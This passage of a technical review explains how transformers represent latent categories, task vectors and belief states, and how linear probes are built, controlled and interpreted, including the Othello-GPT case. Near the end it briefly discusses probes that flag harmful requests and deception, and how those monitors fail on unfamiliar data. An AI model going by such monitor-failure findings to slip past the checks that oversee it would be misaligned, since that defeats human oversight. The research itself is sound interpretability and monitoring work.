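The upper threshold was about 7,000 chains, above which the network should keep counting pairs however long it trains. This figure is an extrapolation from the time the network spent counting pairs before it switched to identification, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². Another estimate, based on the fraction of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000. In the simplified network, the limit rose roughly exponentially with the dimension of φ and fell tenfold when the researchers removed one layer from the decoder. A deeper encoder barely changed it. The network therefore had less difficulty telling thousands of chains apart than retrieving the right table for each.

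With between 94 and 7,000 chains, a network counts early in training and identifies the cluster later, even though its architecture and data stay the same.

A larger K also means fewer training sequences from each chain. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, separated these two effects. In their data, three common chains produced 90 percent of the sequences, and a varying number of rare chains shared the other 10 percent. With that share fixed, their six-layer network switched from identifying to counting at about 150 rare chains. When they increased the share so that each rare chain kept the same amount of data, the network still identified chains with 256 rare ones, the most they tested under that condition. How often each chain recurred therefore mattered more than how many chains there were. Widening the network from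 32 to 512 dimensions also moved the switch from about 32 rare chains to about 390. In a related series, lengthening the training from 30,000 to 100,000 steps roughly doubled the number of rare chains needed for the switch.

### The posterior as a position

Yan and colleagues also worked out what the posterior looks like inside the network. They used three kinds of data: rolls of six-sided loaded dice, Markov chains, and linear regression, in which each sequence lists inputs and noisy outputs of one hidden linear rule. In each case they first trained on three tasks, meaning three dice, chains or rules. They define the task vector θ_k as the average activation late in sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. It is a fixed vector for each task, unlike the φ of Gibson and colleagues, which changes with the sequence. At a given layer, the activation at position t is then approximately

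h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν(s_t),

where μ_t is the average activation at that position and ν(s_t) is a contribution from the current token. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. With three tasks they pick out a point in a triangle whose corners are the task vectors. The point starts near the middle and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

The main finding is that the weights follow the posterior. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain network, they accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the true posterior on new sequences, and the largest weight corresponded to the most probable chain at almost every position. Random vectors of the same length accounted for 16 percent. The formula fits less well near the output, where the activations mostly reflect the upcoming prediction. In the last two layers of that network, it explained 60 and 52 percent of the variance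 in the activations.

With only two clusters, the triangle shrinks to a line. The task vectors add up to zero by definition, so θ_2 = −θ_1 and the middle term of the formula becomes (2β − 1)θ_1, where β is the posterior of the first cluster. The activation moves along a single direction, from −θ_1 when the cluster is certainly the second to θ_1 when it is certainly the first. Such a network would have a cluster-id variable even if no neuron lined up with it. With K > 2 clusters, the posterior needs up to K − 1 dimensions, and no single direction contains all of it.

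Yan and colleagues then replaced the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the triangle with a randomly chosen mixture, let the remaining layers run, and compared the output with the correct prediction for that mixture. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains, and the typical error in regression fell from 2.8 to 1.1. When they swapped two corners of the Markov triangle, the divergence fell only to 0.14, so moving the activation within the right plane was not enough. Moving the activation to the most probable chain's corner gave 0.09, which is worse than the 0.06 for the mixture. The later layers therefore respond to how probable each chain is, not just to which one is most probable.

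### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in one network

A network trained on a few common tasks and many rare ones can both identify and count, and Yan and colleagues found that it does these in different parts of its activation space. For tasks that never occurred in training, the activations were nearly at right angles to the plane of the common tasks. Two random planes in a space of 128 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this result means little on its own. The researchers therefore tracked how the directions that matter most for unfamiliar tasks changed during training. Early on, these directions overlapped with the plane of the common tasks five to nine times as much as expected by chance, and the overlap fell to chance level as the network learned to count.

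They also suppressed each part in turn. In the results below, 100 percent means that the network lost everything it had gained from reading the sequence so far:

| Data | Part suppressed | Loss on common tasks | Loss on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Plane of the common tasks | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Directions for unfamiliar tasks | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Plane of the common tasks | 132% | 13% |
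| Markov chains | Directions for unfamiliar tasks | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Plane of the common tasks | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Directions for unfamiliar tasks | 3% | 85% |

Some values exceed 100 percent because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, which pushes the activation past neutral. Suppressing random directions reduced performance by about 3 percent or less. The interventions separated the two kinds of task cleanly only in the middle layers. In the earliest and last layers, they often impaired performance on both.

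Given this double dissociation, a language model that answers correctly about an invented animal after a page of description may have only counted what the page contains, without using whatever represents "bird". A short description that leaves most of the animal's properties unstated is a better test of a real category, because there is little to count.

The two methods can also contribute to the same prediction. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied sequences in which a hidden variable selects one of the last few tokens, and the next token depends on the selected one. All sequences share one transition table, so training can store it in the network's weights. But how often the variable selects each position differs between sequences, so the network has to estimate this from the sequence itself. D'Angelo and Flammarion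 proved that a three-layer transformer can make a good approximate estimate. For each token, it computes the probability that each earlier position was selected, adds these up over the sequence, and turns the totals into a weight for each position. Networks they trained from scratch closely matched this design. In the design, the position weights are the third layer's attention weights, so someone looking only at the residual stream would find the totals but not the weights.

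### Text that has no short summary

The triangle exists only if the network can compress the text so far into a short summary. It can do this for Markov chains, even when the next state depends on the last ten states instead of one. Yan and colleagues constructed a case where it can't. They took a balanced string of 20 brackets, like (()()) but longer, and scattered the brackets among random tokens while keeping their order. The hidden label was which of the 16,796 possible strings they had used.

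The full sequence of brackets so far left only 2 to 4 percent of the variance in the network's activations unexplained. The number of brackets still open, which one might expect the network to track, left between 58 and 84 percent unexplained, depending on the layer. The network predicted almost as well as possible by keeping the history instead of a summary of it. Where a bracket had to match one much further back, the activations varied widely even among sequences with the same label and the same last three brackets. They never settled around a fixed point for each label, so there were no task vectors to find. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text allow a compact summary.

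### When the hidden variable changes along the way

So far each sequence has had one label, but an ordinary article may switch from birds to aeroplanes and back. The usual model for this is a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden state follows a Markov chain and each token depends on the current state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from such models. They found that a linear readout of the residual stream gives the belief state, the posterior over hidden states updated with each token.

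If b_t(j) is the belief in state j after token x_t, the update is

b_t(j) ∝ P_j(x_t) · Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) T_ij,

where T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and P_j(x_t) is the probability of the token in state j given the text so far. Take an invented article with two hidden states, "bird" and "aeroplane", that keeps its state with probability 0.95 at each token. If the belief in "bird" is 0.90, the possibility of a switch first lowers it to 0.86. If the next token is "feathers" and is four times as probable in the bird state, the belief then rises to 0.96.

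Shai and colleagues' hidden process generated the entire toy language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to English. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents and added one of eight directions to its activations at each token. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. The eight directions were nearly orthogonal and were unrelated in ordinary text. The active direction was the planted variable. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average, and otherwise it moved to one of its two neighbors on a ring of eight.

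Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. Jerpelea also used the writing model's token probabilities in each of the eight states to compute the exact belief state of an ideal observer. A linear readout of the new network's activations, fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others, explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal belief. The readout identified the current state correctly 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing and 76.2 percent for the ideal observer.

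Most of what the readout found does not depend on knowing the ring. A control network trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 percent on the ring documents. Twenty tokens in one state can be enough to identify it without knowing what usually comes before it. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 in R² to knowledge of which states follow which, and checked this on the part of each document before the first switch, where such knowledge cannot help. There the two networks were indistinguishable. Another control, trained on unsteered text, had a low R² but still guessed the state more often than chance, because the eight directions are also features of ordinary English.

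The result of 0.49 is good for such a weak signal. Each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats (natural-log units) of evidence about the state, so an average stay of 20 tokens provided 1 to 2 nats, roughly as much as a single property in the example of kinds A and B.

### A ring drawn by averaging

A belief state gives the probability of each of the eight states, but not how the network arranges them relative to one another. To see the arrangement, Jerpelea computed the average activation for each state and plotted the eight averages in the two dimensions where they differ most. In the later layers, the averages formed a ring in the right order.

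But the averaging could have produced this ring. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2, and these count towards the average for state 3. The previous state is always a neighbor, so such traces pull each state's average towards those of its two neighbors. That alone would produce a ring, even if the network placed the eight states in no particular order.

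Jerpelea therefore recomputed the averages from tokens before the first switch in each document. The ring disappeared from the plot but was still present in a less prominent plane. Jerpelea searched for a plane in which the eight averages trace a circle in ring order and found one that accounted for 38 percent of the variance among them. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, whereas in the two control networks it ranked near the middle. The order of the states in time had thus shaped their arrangement in the network. But Jerpelea did not alter the activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses the ring to make predictions.

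Anyone who averages a language model's activations by topic could make the same mistake. If articles about birds often go on to discuss nests and then trees, the averages for these topics will be closer together just because the activations for each passage retain traces of the previous one.

### From toy networks to large models

On this evidence, training favors a category variable when the cluster recurs often, when the model must recognize it from a short stretch of text, and when the evidence can be condensed into a summary. A large network and long training also help. "Bird" meets all three conditions on the cluster, since it appears in an enormous number of training texts and a sentence or two is usually enough to identify it. A type of contract that appears in a few dozen documents meets them poorly. Contracts are also long and repeat their own terms, so a model can often predict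 the next clause by copying from earlier ones.

This extrapolation calls for caution for several reasons. The toy clusters are separate and unrelated, whereas birds overlap with pets, poultry and dinosaurs. In most of the toy data, the hidden label is also the only thing worth inferring. In real text it competes with the language, the author, the genre and much else, and even Jerpelea's planted ring was not the main pattern among its own eight states. The experiments also mostly compare identifying with counting, but a language model could instead store direct links between properties, as Yudkowsky's Network 1 does. Such links would predict "nest" from "feathers" in a short text with nothing to copy, so success on that test rules out counting but doesn't show that the model has formed a category.

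Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in trained language models. They gave 12 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, prompts containing examples of a word task, such as translating English into French or naming the opposite. They fitted the models' activations as mixtures of five task vectors. The largest weight was on the correct task no more often than chance after one example, but at least 97 percent of the time after four. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, unnatural tasks, such as writing a word twice, stayed mostly outside the space of the ordinary tasks, as in the small networks.

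Their other experiment is closer to a category like "bird", because it concerns a kind of speaker. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements typical of one of three personas (a psychopath, someone interested in science, or an agreeable person) and asked for another statement. As the list of psychopathic statements grew from none to 128, the weight on that persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. The rise is informative but the starting value is not, because an empty list is the same for all three personas and the method then assigns them equal weights. In a version with yes-or-no questions and five personas, the weight also correlated at 0.92 with how strongly the model favored the answer that fitted the persona.

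It is more doubtful that these weights are a posterior. The weight was only 0.50 after four statements and 0.60 after sixteen. Suppose each statement is three times as probable from the right persona as from either of the others. Four statements would then justify a posterior of 0.98. Yan and colleagues also mixed statements from the psychopath and the science enthusiast in lists of 32, and the weight rose almost in proportion to the psychopath's share. Under the same assumption, a posterior over which single persona is speaking would favor a persona with 20 of the statements over one with 12 by 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The model may have inferred a speaker with a mixed character, or the weight may measure the average content of the list. Intervening on the persona vectors could help distinguish these explanations, but Yan and colleagues intervened only in their small networks.

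## Reading the category from activations

People can't see any label a model gives to a passage, so they label the passages themselves and use a probe to test whether the model's activations carry the same distinction. The result depends heavily on which passages they choose.

### Choosing texts, token and layer

The texts about members should cover the whole category, so texts about birds should include penguins and ostriches as well as robins. The texts about non-members should include near misses, such as bats (which fly), platypuses (which have bills and lay eggs) and aeroplanes (which have wings). The two sets should match in everything unrelated to the category. If the bird texts come from an encyclopedia and the others from newspapers, a probe can score well by detecting the source. Pairs such as "The robin landed on the fence" and "The bat landed on the fence" remove such differences.

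When the researcher then sets texts aside for testing, it is better to hold out whole subgroups than to split the texts at random, for example by training on songbirds and mice and testing on penguins and bats. A random split would put sentences about robins in both the training and test sets, and the probe could pass by memorizing robins. Holding out whole styles of text, such as recipes or dialogue, guards against a probe that works only on encyclopedia prose.

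A transformer's activation at one token can reflect only that token and earlier ones, so the researcher should read the activation after the evidence has appeared. A full stop at the end of every description is a good place to read it, because the token is then the same for birds and non-birds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed three language models for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. In every case, the last token separated the labels better than the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens. They had chosen a layer a little less than halfway up each model in advance. They later tested ten depths and found that this layer was, on average, almost as good as the best one. A researcher who hasn't chosen a layer in advance can fit a probe at every layer and choose among them on a separate validation set, since choosing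 on the test set would inflate the score.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability:

p(bird | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The weights w and the offset b are the values that minimize

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y_i is 1 for a bird text and 0 for any other. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The sum w·h + b is the probe's estimate of the log-odds of "bird", the same quantity that added up property by property in the example of kinds A and B.

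The other common method needs no iterative fitting. It takes the average activation of each class and uses the difference as the direction:

w = μ_bird − μ_other,  b = −w·(μ_bird + μ_other)/2.

The offset places the boundary halfway between the mean activations of the two classes, μ_bird and μ_other. This method ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant corrects for that variation with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_bird − μ_other), where Σ is the covariance within the classes.

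Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two entries of the activation differ between birds and other animals. The first is 2 higher for birds on average and has a standard deviation of 2 within each class. The second is 1 higher and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the entries vary independently and follow bell curves, the difference of means weights them 2 and 1 and classifies 73 percent of texts correctly. The Fisher discriminant weights them 0.5 and 4 and classifies 87 percent correctly. But it requires inverting the covariance matrix Σ, which has millions of entries in a large model and has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which moves the direction back towards the difference of means.

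### Why high accuracy can mean nothing

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled texts and a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. A linear probe then has 4,097 adjustable parameters, and to fit the labels exactly it has to satisfy 2,000 equations of the form w·h_i + b = ±1. If the activations are in general position, which roughly means that none of them is a combination of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling. The probe would therefore fit random labels as perfectly as it fits the bird labels.

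Even with 8,000 texts whose activations are in general position, a linear probe can separate about 98 percent of random two-class labellings. The share falls to half at 8,194 texts, which is twice the probe's 4,097 parameters, and to less than one in a thousand at 8,500. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore not useful evidence in most probing studies of large models.

Fresh test texts reveal this kind of fitting, since a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will score 50 percent on them. But a probe that identifies the category from the words can still score well. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2020 study that probed BERT, an early transformer, for hypernymy, the relation of "robin" to "bird". The study found that vocabulary overlap can inflate a probe's score, and concluded that BERT's activations do not consistently reflect hypernymy.

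### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The activations cannot contain these tags, because the researchers had only just invented them. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. They define

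selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but more than 20 points on the control. Shrinking its hidden layer barely lowered its score on the real task, so limiting a probe's size is an easy precaution. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs and units during training, did not reliably help.

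Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent), but its selectivity rose to 31.4. On an untrained network that mixed the same word vectors at random, the probe reached 96.3 percent with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something the network had computed. Accuracy alone would have implied that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

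*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it reached 74 percent accuracy on the control task. By selectivity, it was the least trustworthy of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorize needs more bits, even if it is equally accurate.

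A control can also test for cues other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would correct its answer when inserted into a run where it answered directly. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Somebody probing for "bird" could likewise shuffle the labels within each style of text.

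### A bird probe with invented numbers

For example, a researcher could collect 25 encyclopedia sentences about each of 100 kinds of animal, half of them birds. The researcher trains the probe on the 2,000 sentences about 80 of the kinds and tests it on the other 20, which include penguins and bats. The researcher also writes new sentences about the training kinds and dialogue about the held-out kinds for further tests. For comparison, the researcher trains the same kind of linear probe on the average of each sentence's word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and on the activations of an untrained copy of the model.

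| Test | Trained model | Word embeddings | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, familiar kinds | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| The same, with a random label for each kind | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Held-out kinds | 86% | 68% | 61% |
| Held-out kinds, in dialogue | 79% | 60% | 55% |

The 98 percent score is nearly worthless as evidence, because the word embeddings come close to it and the probe can learn random labels almost as well, leaving a selectivity of 8 points. A probe with a large hidden layer might score 99 percent on the first row and 97 on the second, which would be worse evidence. The third row is much better evidence, because none of the held-out kinds appeared in training and the probe can't rely on remembering them. There, the trained model scores 18 points higher than the word embeddings. In dialogue both scores are lower, but the trained model still leads by 19 points.

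The average can still hide failures on particular kinds of animal. If the probe labels 18 of the 25 bat sentences "bird" and 13 of the 25 penguin sentences "not bird", it is detecting something closer to "small flying animal", which agrees with "bird" for most of the other held-out kinds. The 500 test sentences are also much weaker evidence than 500 independent examples would be, because they cover only 20 kinds of animal.

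Probes for harmful requests show the same pattern with real data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a training set that contained safe prompts with alarming words. The probes' AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. On a different set of prompts, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on the activations were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for word-based classifiers.

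### The Othello board

A low score can also mislead. In the best-known example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model received only the list of moves, never a board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. They then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

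Linear probes did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model and changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, untrained model | Lowest error, Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
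| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | – | 0.4% |

The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, and the third comes from Nanda and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues' own linear probe for black and white never got below 25 percent error.

The labels matter because a linear probe can fail to read a disc's color even when the activation encodes whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign, so its color is the product m·t. Suppose the activation encodes m and t along two directions, and a linear probe computes am + bt + k, with a positive result meaning black. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), require a + b + k and −a − b + k to be positive, and adding these shows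 that k must be positive. The two white cases require a − b + k and −a + b + k to be negative, so k must also be negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t itself, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe computed the board rather than the model. That is unlikely for the board as a whole, because the same nonlinear probe hardly improved on the linear one when applied to the untrained network. In hindsight, the probe performed one multiplication and the model had computed the rest. Both teams also edited the board in the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

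A language model could pose the same problem with "bird". For instance, it might represent whether an animal is the same kind as the one discussed before it. A linear probe for "bird" would then fail until somebody thought of the right labels.

### What later work found in Othello models

The board is readable in other models too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, found evidence that the model computes the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than a single calculation. One rule shifts the model's representation of three neighboring squares towards "theirs" whenever a certain move has occurred and two of those squares are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong,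 and later layers then correct the result. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that late in the game the model often computes the legal moves before the full board becomes readable.

The linear probes may also share a common structure. Reading a board of 64 squares takes 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds each direction from one vector for the square and one for the state. It read the board with 99 percent accuracy using little more than half as many parameters as the separate linear probes, which could be recovered from it.

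A probe can read the board correctly from a model's activations even though the model may treat identical positions differently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared Othello-GPT with a version trained on championship games. The usual tests, including the probe, rated both about equally, but the championship model usually failed to predict the same continuations after different openings that led to the same board. In a transformer trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan, a linear probe read the current intersection correctly 91 percent of the time. Yet the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for allowing the same continuations after pairs of routes that had reached the same place with the same destination. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that even Othello-GPT is imperfect late in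 the game, when the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 percent by move 58.

### Accuracy from layer to layer

Comparing layers within one model helps separate what the model computes from what it receives. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) probed two models with about a billion parameters each for the difference between plain sentences and idioms such as "bite the bullet". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose from the early layers to a plateau of 97.5 percent near the end. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input, at 85 percent, and fell to about chance by the last layer. No layer has combined the words at the input, so Gemma's best result is a word-embedding baseline. The study used only 40 sentences, so 85 percent represents 34 correct answers and is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71 to 93 percent.

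*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recover the token itself. The probes did very well in the earliest layers, and their accuracy did not decline steadily after that. A category can therefore become readable in a model's middle layers while the word is still readable there, so the layers don't divide neatly into early ones that hold words and later ones that hold meanings.

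*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline than an untrained network. It compared two small language models before and after further training that taught them an invented taxonomy. Clustering the activations for the invented entities in a middle-to-late layer recovered the taxonomy only after that training. The models already knew English beforehand, so neither the entities' names nor general knowledge of English can explain the result. Researchers can't make this comparison for a real category such as "bird", because nobody has a copy of the model that knows everything except birds.

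### Probes in new contexts

A probe trained on encyclopedia entries should still work on stories if "bird" has the same direction in both. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how much a difference in direction costs. For a probe built from the difference of class means in one context and used in another, the error is approximately

Φ(−α · ‖u‖ / 2σ).

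Here u is the difference between the class means in the new context, σ is the spread of scores within a class there, and α is the cosine of the angle between u and the same difference in the old context. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the probe's threshold has been moved to the midpoint between the classes in the new context. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error is 2 percent when the directions coincide (α = 1), 5 percent at α = 0.8, 16 percent at α = 0.5, and 50 percent when they are at right angles (α = 0).

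Moderate rotations are thus fairly harmless. When Tsatsos moved probes from base models to versions with further training, the AUC on the original prompt set changed by less than 0.03, although the direction for harm had turned by 17 to 35 degrees (35 degrees is a cosine of 0.82). Larger rotations can make a shared structure look like two unrelated ones. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on ordinary Othello and on a copy with scrambled move names. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine of 0.03, which is what unrelated directions would give. A single rotation in each layer raised it to 0.98, while the same procedure applied to random directions gave 0.68. A probe carried over from one game to the other without the rotation would have failed, even though the model represented both boards in the same way.

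In language models, how well a probe transfers depends on the property it detects. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on some kinds of grammatical error also detected others, though accuracy was on average 7 to 14 percent higher when training and test used the same kind. Probes for uncertainty, which predict whether a model's answer is correct, transfer much worse. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that they do well on familiar data but generally fail on other data. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2025 that some probes for truth fail on sentences as simple as negations.

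When a probe fails to transfer, the problem may be the probe rather than the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the directions a deception probe weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of its training data. They used a language model to pick out the main directions of variation that looked relevant to deception in general, and trained new probes on those alone. This closed 78 percent of the gap between the original probe and one trained directly on the unfamiliar data in one data set, but only 25 percent in another. So the activations contained a more general signal that ordinary training had missed.

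### What a passed or failed probe permits one to say

If a bird probe works on held-out kinds and styles, and clearly beats the word embeddings and the untrained network, we can say that "bird" is readable at that layer by a weighted sum, for the kinds and styles tested. As with Yudkowsky's Network 1, this doesn't show that the model contains a cluster-id variable. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that, in most of the chess models they examined, the board that a probe could read had no causal role in predicting moves.

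A failed probe shows only that this kind of readout, with these labels, did not find the category at this token and layer. Before concluding more, researchers should try other tokens, other layers and other ways of drawing the labels. They can also try a small nonlinear probe, as long as it fails on an untrained network. It also helps to test the same procedure on a distinction the model almost certainly makes, such as animals versus vehicles. If the procedure fails there too, the problem may be in the texts or the fitting.

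When a probe trained on songbirds fails only on penguins, the direction it learned does not extend to penguins. The model may still represent penguins as birds along another direction, or it may represent them mainly as animals that swim.

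## What form the category takes and how widely it is spread

A linear probe can find a category only if some weighted sum of the activations separates members from non-members. "Bird" might have such a weighted sum, or direction, but it might also take up several dimensions or lie along a curve, which would require other readouts. Even a single direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so the form of the category doesn't determine how many neurons take part.

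### Why concepts might have directions

Researchers call the idea that concepts correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. Each concept has a one-dimensional representation, and an activation is the sum of a few of these out of a very large stock:

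h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here v_i is the fixed direction of concept i, and f_i is how strongly that concept is present. At any one token, f_i is zero for most concepts.

The word "linear" has been used for several properties, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023) tries to connect. One is that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". Another is that a concept can be read from the activation with a weighted sum, and a third is that adding a vector to the activation changes the output in the expected way.

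The last step of a language model gives one reason to expect directions. The model multiplies the final activation h by a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y, the token's unembedding vector, and turns the products into probabilities:

P(y | text) ∝ exp(h · γ(y)).

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is linear in h. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) build on this linearity in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. If the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man" whenever a text leaves a person's sex open, then the two difference vectors have the same dot product with the activation h for every such text. Any difference between the two vectors must then be orthogonal to all of these activations.

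Jiang and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't need this strong assumption about the odds. When a text makes the person's sex clear, the wrong word should have a probability near zero. Training therefore keeps lengthening each difference vector, and in the long run they all turn towards the one direction that separates "male" texts from "female" texts by the widest margin. The proof holds the text vectors fixed and assumes that each token determines every concept, so it covers a simplified version of training.

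### A category as a vector

The category "bird" has no word pairs like "king" and "queen", because no word means "sparrow, but not a bird". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such categories. They require that adding the "animal" vector ℓ to the final activation make animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of different animal words, or anything unrelated such as the language of the text.

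Adding ℓ raises the score of each token y by ℓ · γ(y). If "cat" had a larger product with ℓ than "dog", adding ℓ would also favor cats over dogs. So every animal token must have the same product with ℓ. All other tokens must share another value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. The product for members then gives ℓ a natural length, so the category has a full vector and not just a direction.

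Once the vectors' lengths are fixed, the vectors can be combined. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the shape with the alternatives' vectors at its corners. Four alternatives generally form a tetrahedron, and k alternatives form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions. The belief-state triangle in Yan and colleagues' small networks was also a simplex, but in those networks the position inside the triangle tracked a posterior distribution.

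A subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus a second vector at right angles to it. In an invented example, "animal" is (3, 0, 0), "bird" is (3, 2, 0) and "fish" is (3, 0, 2). The difference between bird and fish is (0, 2, −2). Its dot product with the animal vector is zero, so making a text more about animals favors neither birds nor fish.

Under this arrangement, a difference-of-means probe trained on birds and toasters, with toasters at the origin, has the bird vector as its weights. It gives 13 for a bird, 0 for a toaster and 9 for a fish. The threshold halfway between birds and toasters is 6.5, so the probe classifies every fish as a bird. Weights equal to bird minus animal, (0, 2, 0), give 4 for a bird and 0 for a toaster or a fish. Near misses in the training set, such as fish, push a probe towards this second set of weights.

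### What Park and colleagues measured

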